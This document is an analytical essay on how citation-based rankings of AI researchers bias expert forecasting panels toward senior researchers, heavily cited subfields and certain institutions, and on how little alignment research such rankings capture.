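Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the top 1 per cent of people start 2.33 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. To find their share of citations, we weight each person by their citation count. Someone z standard deviations above the middle has e^(σz) times the median count, and multiplying the bell curve by that factor gives a bell curve of the same width, moved up by σ. The cut-off is therefore 2.33 − σ above the middle of the new curve. With σ = 1.3 that is 1.03, and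 about 15 per cent of the citations lie beyond it.

The figure 1.3 appears in the literature with two meanings. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that articles from different fields follow nearly the same curve once each count is divided by the average for its field and year. They fitted σ² = 1.3, which makes σ about 1.14 and gives the top 1 per cent of articles about 12 per cent of citations. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) gives a range of 1 to 1.2. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) reports 1.29 for articles grouped by institution. According to *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles* (2015), which cites values of σ² as high as 2.8, fields vary more than the word "universality" suggests.

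Those fits describe articles, but panels are made up of people. Solving the formula for σ with Nielsen and Andersen's shares gives about 1.25 for scientists in 2000 and 1.52 in 2015. The last column of the table applies each spread to a hypothetical field of a million authors, a modest size given that Lu and colleagues counted 5.3 million people with at least one computer science paper.

| Spread σ | Where the value comes from | Share held by the top 1% | Citations of the 200th author in a million, as a multiple of the median |
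|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Articles, low end of the range | 9% | 34 |
| 1.14 | Articles, after dividing by field averages | 12% | 57 |
| 1.29 | Articles grouped by institution | 15% | 96 |
| 1.52 | Scientists in 2015, from their 21% share | 21% | about 220 |
| 1.67 | Articles in rehabilitation, the widest field | 26% | about 370 |

The true multiples are probably larger. The 2014 study of institutions and journals found that the highest citation counts exceed what a lognormal curve predicts, and a top-200 list contains only counts from that range.

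Few people reach such a multiple through steady output. The researchers on FRI's list who were drawn from the OpenAlex database had a median of 137,732 citations but a median h-index of only 55, where the h-index is the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone with exactly those figures would have at most 55 citations on any paper outside their best 55, so even 300 further papers would add no more than 16,500. The other 121,000 or so must come from the best 55, at an average of about 2,200 each, and one or two famous papers may well account for most of the total. The medians may belong to different people, and FRI had data for only 68 per cent of the group, but the arithmetic would be similar for anyone near them.

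*Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* found that even among Nobel laureates and other winners of international prizes, about 15 per cent of a scientist's papers drew about 85 per cent of the scientist's citations. A top ranking therefore often reflects one or two results that became standard tools, and everyone who co-wrote them ranks equally high. Twenty-five such papers, each with eight different authors, could fill a list of 200.

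### Would another count give the same names?

The choice of measure greatly changes which researchers make a ranking. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed the top 100 AI researchers in the United States by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, using papers published between 2010 and 2021. The three lists contained 217 different people, where identical lists would have contained 100 and lists with no overlap 300. At least 134 people therefore appeared on only one list, and at most 41 appeared on all three. A panel organiser who switched measures would send many of the invitations to different people.

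Changing how co-authors share credit could matter just as much. If only first authors received credit, Bengio would get none for the two papers described above, because their first authors are Ian Goodfellow and LeCun. The Transformer paper would put one person on a list instead of eight. This rule would tend to replace lab heads with the junior researchers who did the work under them.

The effect of the time window is harder to judge. Müller and Bostrom counted citations over all years, while FRI counted papers from 2012 onwards. Sun and colleagues compared authors' ranks in the first and second five years of their careers and found that most stayed in the same tenth of their cohort or moved to an adjacent one. Those in the top tenth were about 19 percentage points more likely to stay there than a simple model of movement predicted. This suggests that many leading researchers would still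 rank highly under a different window. But the top 200 of a field is a far smaller group than the top tenth of a cohort, and small differences are enough to move someone across a cut-off so near the top of the distribution.

Lifetime totals also look stable because each later total contains the earlier one. Traag explains that even if a researcher's citations each year were entirely random, the total after t years would have a correlation of √(t/(t + d)) with the total d years later. For a 20-year career and a five-year gap, the correlation is 0.89. An organiser therefore learns little about whether the same people are still doing the most influential work from a close match between this year's lifetime ranking and the one from five years ago.

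Citation counts also differ between databases. Google Scholar counts citations in books and in preprints posted anywhere on the internet. OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science usually give lower totals and rank researchers in a different order, according to Scientific American. Machine-learning researchers routinely post preprints, so the choice of database probably matters more for them than for most scientists.

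### Faults in the records

A database has to match each paper to the right "Chen" or "Smith", and it can mistakenly merge several people into one record or split one person across several. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an OpenAlex record for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications and an h-index of 254, figures that can hardly belong to one person. According to the paper, such errors are especially common for Chinese names. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, found a "Long Chen" record with more than 490 works from over 120 institutions.

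Databases often split one researcher's papers across several records. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) compared OpenAlex and Dimensions at 30 institutions and found that OpenAlex had assigned more than one identifier to 35.1 per cent of researchers, against 19.6 per cent for Dimensions. Ignoring identifiers that held a single paper lowered the OpenAlex figure only to 32.8 per cent. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, checked 100 OpenAlex authors by hand and put the accuracy at 96 per cent. The two results may be compatible, because a split record can list only papers that belong to the researcher and still leave out some of their work, which a check of the listed papers would not detect.

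Split records had a negligible effect in *Beyond coauthorship*, where joining every suspected pair would have added at most 123 links to a network of 83,035, but one split record can keep a real person off a list of 200. Organisers are more likely to notice merged records, because these rise to the top, where staff searching for an email address will soon find that no such person exists. Nobody looks below the cut-off, where split records fall. Database errors therefore cause coverage error mainly through splits.

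Publication dates are unreliable too. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) compared 463 papers in OpenAlex with Clarivate's records and found a different publication year for 162 of them. FRI used dates to exclude work before 2012, to adjust citations for a paper's age and to sort authors into career stages. A one-year error would rarely matter for the 2012 cutoff, but it could for the age adjustment. A two-year-old paper with 1,000 citations scores 500 a year, but only 333 if it is dated a year too early.

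Researchers can also distort the counts on purpose. Traag cites evidence that self-citation rose in Italy after it introduced a new evaluation system for promotions, and that researchers may cite one another more heavily once funding depends on performance. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, told the reporter covering Bengio's record that raw counts are "crude metrics" that some less scrupulous researchers have learned to manipulate. Manipulation is unlikely to put anyone in the top 200, because that would take tens of thousands of false citations. It could more plausibly get someone past a low threshold, such as FRI's threshold of 1,000 citations for some recommended people.

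### The case for counting anyway

A citation ranking takes little work to compile, and survey organisers cannot easily skew it, because it combines small judgements from thousands of researchers who were not thinking about the survey. Peer nomination and hand-picking offer much weaker protection against organisers who favour people with opinions like their own. Differences between fields matter for a mixed panel, but *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* (Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo, 2013) estimates that they explain only about 14 per cent of overall citation inequality, so most of the inequality is between papers in the same field.

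Citation counts also correlate with the judgement of other scientists, but the published correlations range from 0.3 to 0.97. The high figures come from comparing universities' totals. A large university has more highly cited papers and more papers that reviewers rate as excellent because it has more papers, so the two totals would rise together even if citations had nothing to do with quality. The low figures come from comparing single papers. Traag expects the correlation for individual researchers, the level that matters for a panel, to be only slightly higher than for papers.

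A correlation of 0.3 looks better when compared with how well reviewers agree with one another. In data from Italy's national research assessment, reviewers' scores matched citation measures about as well as they matched other reviewers' scores. This is the strongest evidence in favour of counting citations, because it suggests that replacing the ranking with one expert's opinion of each candidate would cost far more and might be no more consistent. It doesn't show that either method finds the best scientists, because research quality has no direct measure and a famous employer may raise both a paper's citations and its reviews.

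The protection against biased organisers is also only partial. They can't choose the names, but they choose the database, the topics, the starting year and the way co-authors share credit, and CSET's three lists show how much one such choice can matter. Publishing these rules in advance, with the list of topics, would let a critic repeat the selection, and FRI has published its own in detail. The critic may still get different names, because the database can change. In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, 66 per cent of the works missing from researchers' OpenAlex records were listed under identifiers that the database had created in or after November 2025, several months after FRI launched its panel.

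## How strongly do citation rankings favour senior researchers?

Citations accumulate over a career, so a ranking by total citations favours people who started early, even if their work is no better than anyone else's. The physicist Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, the paper that introduced the h-index, gives a simple model of how fast they accumulate. A researcher publishes p papers a year, and each paper earns c new citations in every later year. After n years the oldest paper has about cn citations and the newest has none, so the average is about cn/2. There are pn papers, and the total is therefore about

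pn × cn/2 = pcn²/2.

If publication and citation rates stay constant, a researcher's total citations grow with the square of career length, so doubling the length of a career quadruples the total. If two equally good researchers each write four papers a year, and each paper earns five citations a year, the one with a six-year career has about 360 citations. The one with a 24-year career has about 5,760, or 16 times as many. The ratio would be the same at any other rates, as long as both researchers shared them.

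Real careers depart from this model in two ways. First, output tends to rise with age, which widens the gap. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors' output rises steeply from age 28 to 40, then more slowly until about 50. If a professor with a large group co-authors twelve papers a year and a student writes two, the gap grows from 16:1 to 96:1.

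Papers also stop earning citations, which narrows the gap. In condensed matter physics, the average paper's citations peak about three years after publication and then decay, according to *The h-index and multi-author h_m-index for individual researchers in condensed matter physics* (2019). If each paper earned citations steadily for six years and none afterwards, the 24-year career would lead by only 7 to 1. However, some of the papers at the top of a citation ranking go on earning citations for much longer than average.

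### Two ways to shrink the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's first correction was to ignore papers published before 2012, which left about 13 years of work to count in 2025. A 24-year career then scores pc × 13²/2, 4.7 times the score of a six-year career. In the model, a researcher with 15 years' experience gets the same score as one with 40, because only their work since 2012 counts.

The institute applied its second correction only to the group of 100 early- and mid-career authors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that staff divided each paper's citations by the paper's age and added up the results for each author. In the model, every paper now scores c regardless of age, and an author with n years of papers scores pcn. Authors with long careers still have more papers, so with this correction alone, an author with 24 years of papers scores four times as much as one with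 six. With both corrections, the ratio is 13 to 6, or about 2.2 to 1.

However, the institute limited that group to people whose first publication was at most twelve years old, so nobody with a 24-year career could enter it. It ranked early-career authors (up to six years) and mid-career authors (seven to twelve) in a single pool, where someone with twelve years scores four times as high as an equally good colleague with three. Separate quotas would have protected the youngest better. The institute's later additions leaned towards senior people. It added 100 more early- and mid-career authors, but also 50 more from the top-cited list, 75 senior authors and the leading professors at ten highly ranked departments.

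Hirsch proposed a more thorough correction, which is to divide the h-index by the number of years since a person's first paper. In his model the h-index grows in proportion to career length, so it also favours the 24-year career by 4 to 1, and the division removes this advantage completely. A successful physicist scores about 1, such as an h-index of 20 after 20 years. Hirsch warns that the first paper can be a misleading starting point, and that the measure fails once a researcher slows down. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor the institute ranked people this way.

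### A field full of newcomers

The size of the gap matters more in AI than in most sciences because so many AI researchers are new. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though one of the five did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the growth a little. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025 at a slightly different set of five conferences. More than half of the papers from those nine years appeared in the last three.

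Part of the growth in papers may come from researchers each publishing more, rather than from an increase in the number of researchers. But survey evidence also suggests that many researchers are fairly new. Grace and colleagues report that half of the respondents to ESPAI's 2023 round had worked in their area of AI for five years or less.

The table applies the different gaps to an invented field of 90,000 newcomers with six-year careers and 10,000 senior researchers with 24-year careers. Within each group, citations follow a lognormal curve with a spread of 1.3, close to the figure for scientists in 2000. If career length made no difference, newcomers would fill 180 of the top 200 places.

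| How the ranking counts | Lead of a 24-year career over a six-year one | Newcomers in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All citations, papers earn them indefinitely | 16 to 1 | 1 |
| All citations, papers earn them for six years | 7 to 1 | 15 |
| Only papers from 2012 onwards | 4.7 to 1 | 39 |
| Each paper's citations divided by its age | 4 to 1 | 53 |
| Both corrections | 2.2 to 1 | 120 |

The average veteran has only a modest advantage, but veterans take nearly all the places at the top of the list because the cut-off is so far out in the tail. Müller and Bostrom ranked researchers by citations over all years, as in the first two rows. The institute's list of 200 top-cited authors corresponds to the third row. Even that list would give newcomers only about a fifth of the places, though they make up nine-tenths of the field.

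### The leading American researchers in 2022

CSET ranked top American AI researchers in three lists, by papers, citations and h-index. All three lists use the same 460,609 AI papers, published between 2010 and 2021 by authors at American institutions. In September 2022, CSET staff looked up the careers of the 217 people on the combined list, so the career data describe the field just before the launch of ChatGPT.

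Sixty-one per cent of the men and 72 per cent of the women, or roughly 134 people, were late in their careers or had retired. This fits the arithmetic, since a twelve-year window limits the advantage of a 24-year career over a six-year one to 4 to 1, and a 4-to-1 gap gave veterans about three-quarters of the list in the invented field.

The match should be treated with caution. CSET does not give the career stages of American AI researchers in general, and it merged the three lists before counting, so the researchers in the citation ranking may be younger or older than those in the combined list. The ranking by number of papers probably adds many heads of large laboratories. Its top author averaged 75 papers a year, and CSET asks whether anyone can contribute meaningfully to so many. The citation ranking also contained more company staff than the other two.

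The 217 researchers were also alike in gender and employer. Only 14 (6 per cent) were women, compared with about a tenth of the authors ESPAI invited worldwide in 2023. Sixty-two per cent had worked at one of ten universities and companies, including 38 at Google, 21 in the University of California system and 17 at Stanford. A forecasting panel chosen from this list could draw well over half its members from these ten institutions. This concentration may matter as much as age, because Goldman's point about experts who are not independent applies most strongly to people who share an employer.

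CSET acknowledges that well-connected researchers cite one another and tend to overlook people who are early in their careers or at lesser-known institutions. It used the three measures anyway because they are easy to compare and AI employers use them.

### Who replies

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, invited authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average invitee. The overall response rate was 15 per cent, so about one in ten of them replied. Grace and colleagues based this comparison on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, estimating each person's citations and other traits from public information.

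Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were also slightly less senior than the people it targeted. Across all types of expert, their average age was 37, compared with 40 in the target group, and half had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56 per cent of those invited. The top-cited computer scientists who joined averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among those invited. The institute corrected for age, experience and several other traits by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights step by step until the sample matches known totals on each trait. This did not substantially change any result.

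### Do senior researchers answer differently?

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) breaks down one answer by seniority. Respondents divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and the table gives the share of each group who put at least 5 per cent on "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

| Group | Share giving at least 5% to "extremely bad" |
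|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| In current field 5 years or more | 54.4% |
| In current field 10 years or more | 51.4% |
| In current field 20 years or more | 48.0% |

The groups overlap because each threshold includes everyone above it, and this hides some of the differences between people. A researcher with 12,000 citations who began a doctorate in 1999 and stayed in the same field appears in every row. Participants with at least 100 citations were more worried than the whole sample, so those with fewer than 100 must have been less worried. More than 62.3 per cent of those with 100 to 999 citations must have been worried, because those with 1,000 or more pull the group's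 figure down. Concern therefore rises and then falls with citations, which a single trend line would not show.

The pattern is steadier for years in the field. About half the respondents had worked in their area for five years or more, so the 54.4 per cent for that group implies roughly 61 per cent among people with less experience, which is 13 points above the figure for people with 20 years or more.

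AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on this opinion. That is fair if seniority is measured by citations, since a panel made up only of respondents with 10,000 citations would have differed from the whole sample by 1.5 points. The lower response rate of well-cited researchers also makes little difference. If people with at least 1,000 citations were a fifth of the respondents, correcting for their lower response rate would change the overall figure by about 0.1 points.

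The conclusion is too strong for time in the field. The ten-point difference between the most experienced people and the whole sample is large enough to take seriously, but there are two reasons for caution. The table gives no group sizes, and if only 150 people had 20 years' experience, their figure would have a standard error of about four points. The median answer in the whole sample was also exactly 5 per cent, so many people were at the threshold, where changing an answer from 5 to 4 per cent moves a person to the other side.

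Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in ESPAI's first round, in 2016, people with less time in the field and fewer citations were more optimistic about its timing. The 2023 finding deserves more weight because it rests on far more answers.

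All of these veterans had published at a leading venue in the previous year, because ESPAI's sample was drawn from recent authors at those venues. A citation ranking also includes people who have moved into management, changed subject or retired, and ESPAI's data can't show whether they agree with colleagues who still write papers.

### Age and generation

Even a real difference between veterans and newcomers could have several causes. Someone who started in 2003 had 20 years in the field by 2023. They may worry less about extinction because of what they learned in those years, which is an age effect. Or they may worry less because they trained when AI systems were weak and few colleagues discussed the subject, which is a cohort effect and would last however long they worked. No statistical method can separate the two effects using a single survey, because everyone answers in the same year,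 so a person's years of experience determine their starting year.

Repeating the survey helps only partly. If researchers who started in 2003 grew more worried between 2016 and 2023, the cause could be seven more years of experience or events in those years that affected every generation. Any later sample of veterans also omits the views of researchers who have left. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 authors who had published at two top machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, between 2003 and 2012. Those who stopped publishing there after 2012 tended to be more junior and less productive.

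### Perspective or distance from the work

AI has a history of confident predictions followed by disappointment, and funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Most people with 20 years in the field in 2023 probably started after both collapses, which weakens the argument by defenders of senior panels that long experience gives perspective on hype. The great surprise of their careers was a technology that did better than expected. Bao and colleagues describe how, before 2012, most machine-learning researchers considered deep neural networks impractical to run and theoretically inelegant. Then a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the change that led to today's systems. The mainstream of the field largely failed to anticipate that change. Researchers who lived through it had seen experienced people underestimate a technology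 as well as overestimate one.

The opposite argument is that younger authors do more of the hands-on work with current systems. That work is recent for everybody. Up to 2022, the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied had fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword. In 2025 they had 3,720. A student who has spent three years training and testing large language models may know more about their behaviour than the professor listed last on the paper.

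The direct evidence on whether seniority keeps people away from new ideas is mixed. In *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, professors cited increasingly recent literature until about age 40 and increasingly old literature afterwards. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) examined 213,756 articles in astronomy, mathematics, robotics, ecology and economics and found that senior authors cited more old foundational work but were generally as close to the research front as their juniors. This study covered only core journals, so it would miss older scientists who had moved to minor ones.

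The closest test for AI comes from Bao and colleagues, who used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each author's new papers were to that author's earlier ones. After 2012, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference that year. Researchers who kept to their old subjects published more papers, but those papers had less influence. A second analysis, which matched 926 pairs of similar authors, found a difference of about one point that could be due to chance.

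According to the abstract, previously successful researchers adapted more slowly, but this effect comes almost entirely from how many papers they published. One additional paper in the previous year was associated with three to four more points of persistence, while moving from the bottom to the top of the citation scale was associated with fewer than two. Because the model gives every author a separate baseline, it compares good and bad years within the same career and reveals little about whether famous researchers adapt more slowly than obscure ones. Bao and colleagues found no strong evidence that influence declined as researchers grew older, and output rose. In one of the earlier cases they review, senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones.

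Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how often scientists across all fields produced highly disruptive papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without also citing the older work behind them. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing such a paper fell with age for everyone, but was consistently higher for those who kept entering new fields. Late in their careers, these scientists produced disruptive work about as often as specialists did at the start of theirs. The researchers distinguished the two groups by how quickly a person's number of fields grew as they published more papers. For Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, the number of fields grew by about 65 per cent each time his number of papers doubled, compared with about 17 per cent for a specialist physicist in the study.

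The generalists also published fewer papers a year. In Hirsch's model, total citations are proportional to annual output, so a citation ranking would place generalists below specialists of the same age unless their papers drew enough extra citations to compensate. The ranking would therefore tend to leave out the senior researchers most likely to have kept up with a changing field.

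## Which subfields of AI do citation rankings favour?

Two AI researchers of the same age and ability can have very different citation totals because they work on different subjects. When organisers rank the whole field together, most of the panel comes from the subjects whose papers get the most citations.

### Why fields differ

The length of a field's reference lists limits how many citations its papers can share. Suppose a field publishes the same number of papers every year, each paper lists the same number of references, and every reference points to another paper in the field. Over its lifetime, the average paper then collects as many citations as it lists references. If papers in one field list 40 references and papers in another list 20, the first field's average is twice as high, even if its work is no better.

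The number of papers cancels out of this calculation, but growth in that number raises the average. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the output of five leading AI conferences grew by about 30 per cent a year between 2017 and 2025. If authors mostly cite work that is two years old, a paper in a field growing that fast has 1.3², or 1.69, times as many later papers to cite it as one in a stable field. The average number of citations per paper therefore rises from r to 1.69r.

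Larger fields have an advantage at the top of a citation ranking. If citations follow a lognormal curve with a spread of 1.3, the one-in-100,000 researcher has about 4.6 times as many citations as the one-in-1,000 researcher. The most-cited person in a field of 100,000 will therefore usually have several times the citations of the most-cited person in a field of 1,000, even if the two fields have the same median.

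Citations also build up sooner in fast-moving fields, which helps younger researchers. Some fields draw citations from other fields as well. A hospital team that uses an image-recognition network, for example, cites the paper that introduced it, adding to the citations from image-recognition researchers. Reusable work, such as methods, datasets and software, gains most from this.

### Five subfields since 2000

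*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* measured several of these differences in 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. The researchers sorted papers by conference into the five subfields used by CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, and took the citations from OpenAlex. They calculated an h-index for each conference as if one author had written all its papers.

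| Subfield | Conferences | Papers | Conference h-indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 28,934 | All above 350; CVPR 634 |
| Machine learning | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | 23,135 | NeurIPS and ICML 300 to 400; ICLR about 200 |
| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 24,248 | IJCAI about 200 |
| Natural language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 7,280 | NAACL about 200 |
| Web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 23,025 | SIGIR about 200 |

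A conference with more papers is more likely to have a high h-index, so computer vision's lead comes partly from its size. But vision papers also collected citations faster. Among papers that reached 25 citations, those in vision took about 800 days on average, the shortest time of the five. Among the most cited fifth of vision papers, the time to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400 during the 2010s. The researchers suggest that standard test sets make vision results quick to reproduce.

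Vision and machine learning were also cited across the widest range of disciplines. The researchers measured this with Shannon entropy, which is higher when citations are spread more evenly over more disciplines. The average was about 2.0 for these two subfields and 1.4 for web research. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.0 is equivalent to an even spread over about seven disciplines, and 1.4 to an even spread over about four.

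The ranking of vision above machine learning is less certain than the gap between those two and web research. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 25,673 papers at the three machine-learning conferences from 2017 to 2023, more than the comparison has for the whole period since 2000, so the comparison is missing many papers. OpenAlex also counts different versions of a paper separately. The comparison gives the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks 9,420 citations, less than a tenth of its Google Scholar total. The comparison's researchers expect such errors to mostly leave the subfields' relative positions unchanged, but so large an undercount for one of machine learning's best-known papers makes that hard to rely on.

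Modest differences in citations between subfields become large differences in representation when organisers invite only the most cited researchers. Suppose two subfields each have 10,000 researchers and the same spread of 1.3, but researchers in one have three times as many citations as their counterparts in the other. If organisers invite the top 100 from a combined ranking, about 93 will come from the more cited subfield.

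### Dividing by the field's average

The usual remedy is a field-normalised citation score, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A paper with 400 citations in a field that averages 100 scores 4. A paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 6, so it ranks higher despite having fewer citations. Organisers can add up a person's scores, which favours people who publish a lot, or average them, which favours people who publish a few highly cited papers.

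A paper's score depends on how its field is defined. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, found an average of 16 citations for AI articles published between 2018 and 2023 and 28 for articles on AI safety. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found an average of about 48 for papers on the safety of large language models that do not introduce a benchmark. Dividing by these averages gives a safety paper with 60 citations a score of 3.8 as an AI paper, 2.1 as a safety paper and 1.3 as a language-model safety paper. The averages come from different databases and periods, so a proper calculation would give different figures, but the score would still fall when the paper was compared with a more heavily cited group.

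A few famous papers also pull up a field's average. The AI bias research in *Whose fairness?* has a mean of 93.5 citations. A paper with 50 citations scores only 0.53 relative to that mean, although it has more than five times the median. Ranking papers by percentile within their field avoids this problem, but the analyst still has to define the field.

### The topics behind LEAP's ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute did not normalise by field when it ranked computer scientists for LEAP, but it counted only papers it classed as AI towards an author's total. OpenAlex assigns each paper up to three topics from a fixed classification. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute included papers from OpenAlex's categories for artificial intelligence and for computer vision if any of their topics was on a list of 42.

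The list includes machine learning for mineral prospecting, earthquake early warning and solar radiation forecasting, as well as photonic reservoir computing, which uses light to process signals. No topic on it is named for AI safety or alignment. The closest are adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, and explainable AI.

The odd topics do little harm, because a specialist in mineral prospecting is unlikely to come near the top-cited group. The missing topics matter more. An alignment paper can still count if OpenAlex files it under reinforcement learning or natural language processing, and many alignment papers probably qualify that way. But a paper on how governments should test dangerous models might receive only topics from law or political science, and then its citations wouldn't count towards its author's total. A researcher whose papers all fall outside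 the 42 topics can't enter the ranking, however many citations they have.

This probably makes little difference to the top 200, because few alignment specialists would make the list even if all their papers counted. It could matter for the institute's group of 100 early- and mid-career authors, where a few recent papers can decide who gets in. Someone with three two-year-old papers of 1,000 citations each scores 1,500 on the institute's age-adjusted measure, and loses a third of that if OpenAlex files one of them elsewhere.

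A fixed list also goes out of date. Almost a fifth of the papers that Khanbayov and Kurban counted for 2025 concerned language models, and the number on diffusion models, which generate images from noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101. The institute's list has no topic named for either, although it has one for generative adversarial networks, an older method of producing images.

The institute chose some of its economists more flexibly, by searching titles, abstracts and keywords in a branch of the economics literature for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". A similar search for alignment researchers could use the word "alignment", but the results would need some cleaning because biologists also write about aligning DNA sequences. The institute chose some computer scientists by conference reviewers' ratings, without a topic filter, which gave alignment researchers a fairer chance. However,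 it dropped the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, a natural place to publish new tests of model behaviour.

### Ranking each subfield separately

AMiner, an academic search service that began at Tsinghua University in Beijing, publishes AI 2000, a list of the most cited scholars in each AI subfield. The original 2020 list named about 100 people in each of 20 subfields. The list counts recent work. For example, HKUST's *AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award Honorable Mention (2024)* records a data mining award for contributions between 2014 and 2023.

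Separate lists prevent one heavily cited subfield from crowding out the others. In the invented example above, equal quotas would raise the less cited subfield from 7 places to 50. Organisers would also not need to calculate field averages.

Equal quotas distort the panel when subfields differ in size. A hundred places are a tenth of a subfield with 1,000 researchers but only 0.2 per cent of one with 50,000. To describe the profession's opinion, a researcher would have to give the smaller subfield less weight, which requires an estimate of how many people work in each. Separate lists also still favour people with long careers and famous co-authors within every subfield.

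Citation rankings also depend on which subfields the organiser chooses to rank. AMiner's original 20 included computer graphics and databases but not AI safety, so alignment researchers had to qualify under another heading. People who divide their work between subfields are at a particular disadvantage. If the cut-off is 10,000 citations in both machine learning and language processing, a researcher with 6,000 in each misses both lists, while someone with 10,000 in one and none in the other qualifies.

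### How much alignment research is there?

Setting a quota for alignment requires deciding which papers count as alignment research. ETO found no authoritative journal of AI safety and no single category for the subject in the main research repositories. It therefore wrote its own definition, which CSET staff refined by labelling articles by hand.

Recent counts give very different answers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that safety research neglects racial harm, and tests this by using a language model to classify papers by title and abstract. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) selects papers by keyword and then checks them with a language model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only research on generative AI.

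| Count | Papers examined | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Papers on safety alone, leaving out those that also cover ethics | 2.8% |
| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
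| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |

The differences come from both middle columns. Strauss and colleagues include reliability and divide by a much smaller body of research. Silva puts robustness and the explanation of narrow models in a separate category from safety, so LEAP's two nearest topics largely don't count as safety. For the leading conferences, Silva's 6.4 per cent is the best recent figure, although it covers the security and interpretation of advanced models as well as alignment in the strict sense.

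### Do alignment papers attract few citations?

ETO's averages suggest the opposite, at least under a broad definition, since safety articles drew 75 per cent more citations than AI articles in general. If researchers' totals followed the same ratio, a group making up 3 per cent of a field of 100,000 people would fill about 20 of the top 200 places, more than three times its share. However, safety articles may appear in better venues than the average AI article. The median paper at the 13 conferences in the subfield comparison has about 25 citations. That is close to the average for safety articles, which a few famous papers will have raised.

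Timing is a better explanation than low citation rates for any shortage of alignment specialists at the top of a ranking. Silva's percentages imply about 35 safety papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025, so nearly three-fifths of the 2,182 published over those six years appeared in 2025. Papers that reached 25 citations have recently taken about 700 days to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute compiled its list in 2025 and ignored any paper with fewer than 30 citations, so it must have ignored most of the recent literature on alignment.

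Few people have had time to build a record in AI safety. Of the 9,634 authors whose papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection were purely about safety, only 1,233 had more than one paper in it. Many of the rest are probably students or researchers from other subfields who joined a single project.

### Work that never reaches a conference

All of these counts also miss part of the field. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review, because the researchers might have counted the same paper twice and could not search for every relevant preprint. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed research, though it acknowledges that safety work often appears first in preprints. It also leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers post and debate their work.

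In some areas almost nothing goes through peer review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examined research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The work it cites on alignment safety cases comes from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. None of it had undergone formal peer review, probably because AI developers work to short deadlines.

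Safety organisations' own publications can be a better guide to the field than a database. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from some individual authors and 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the Forecasting Research Institute. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 includes the car-parts maker Bosch but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

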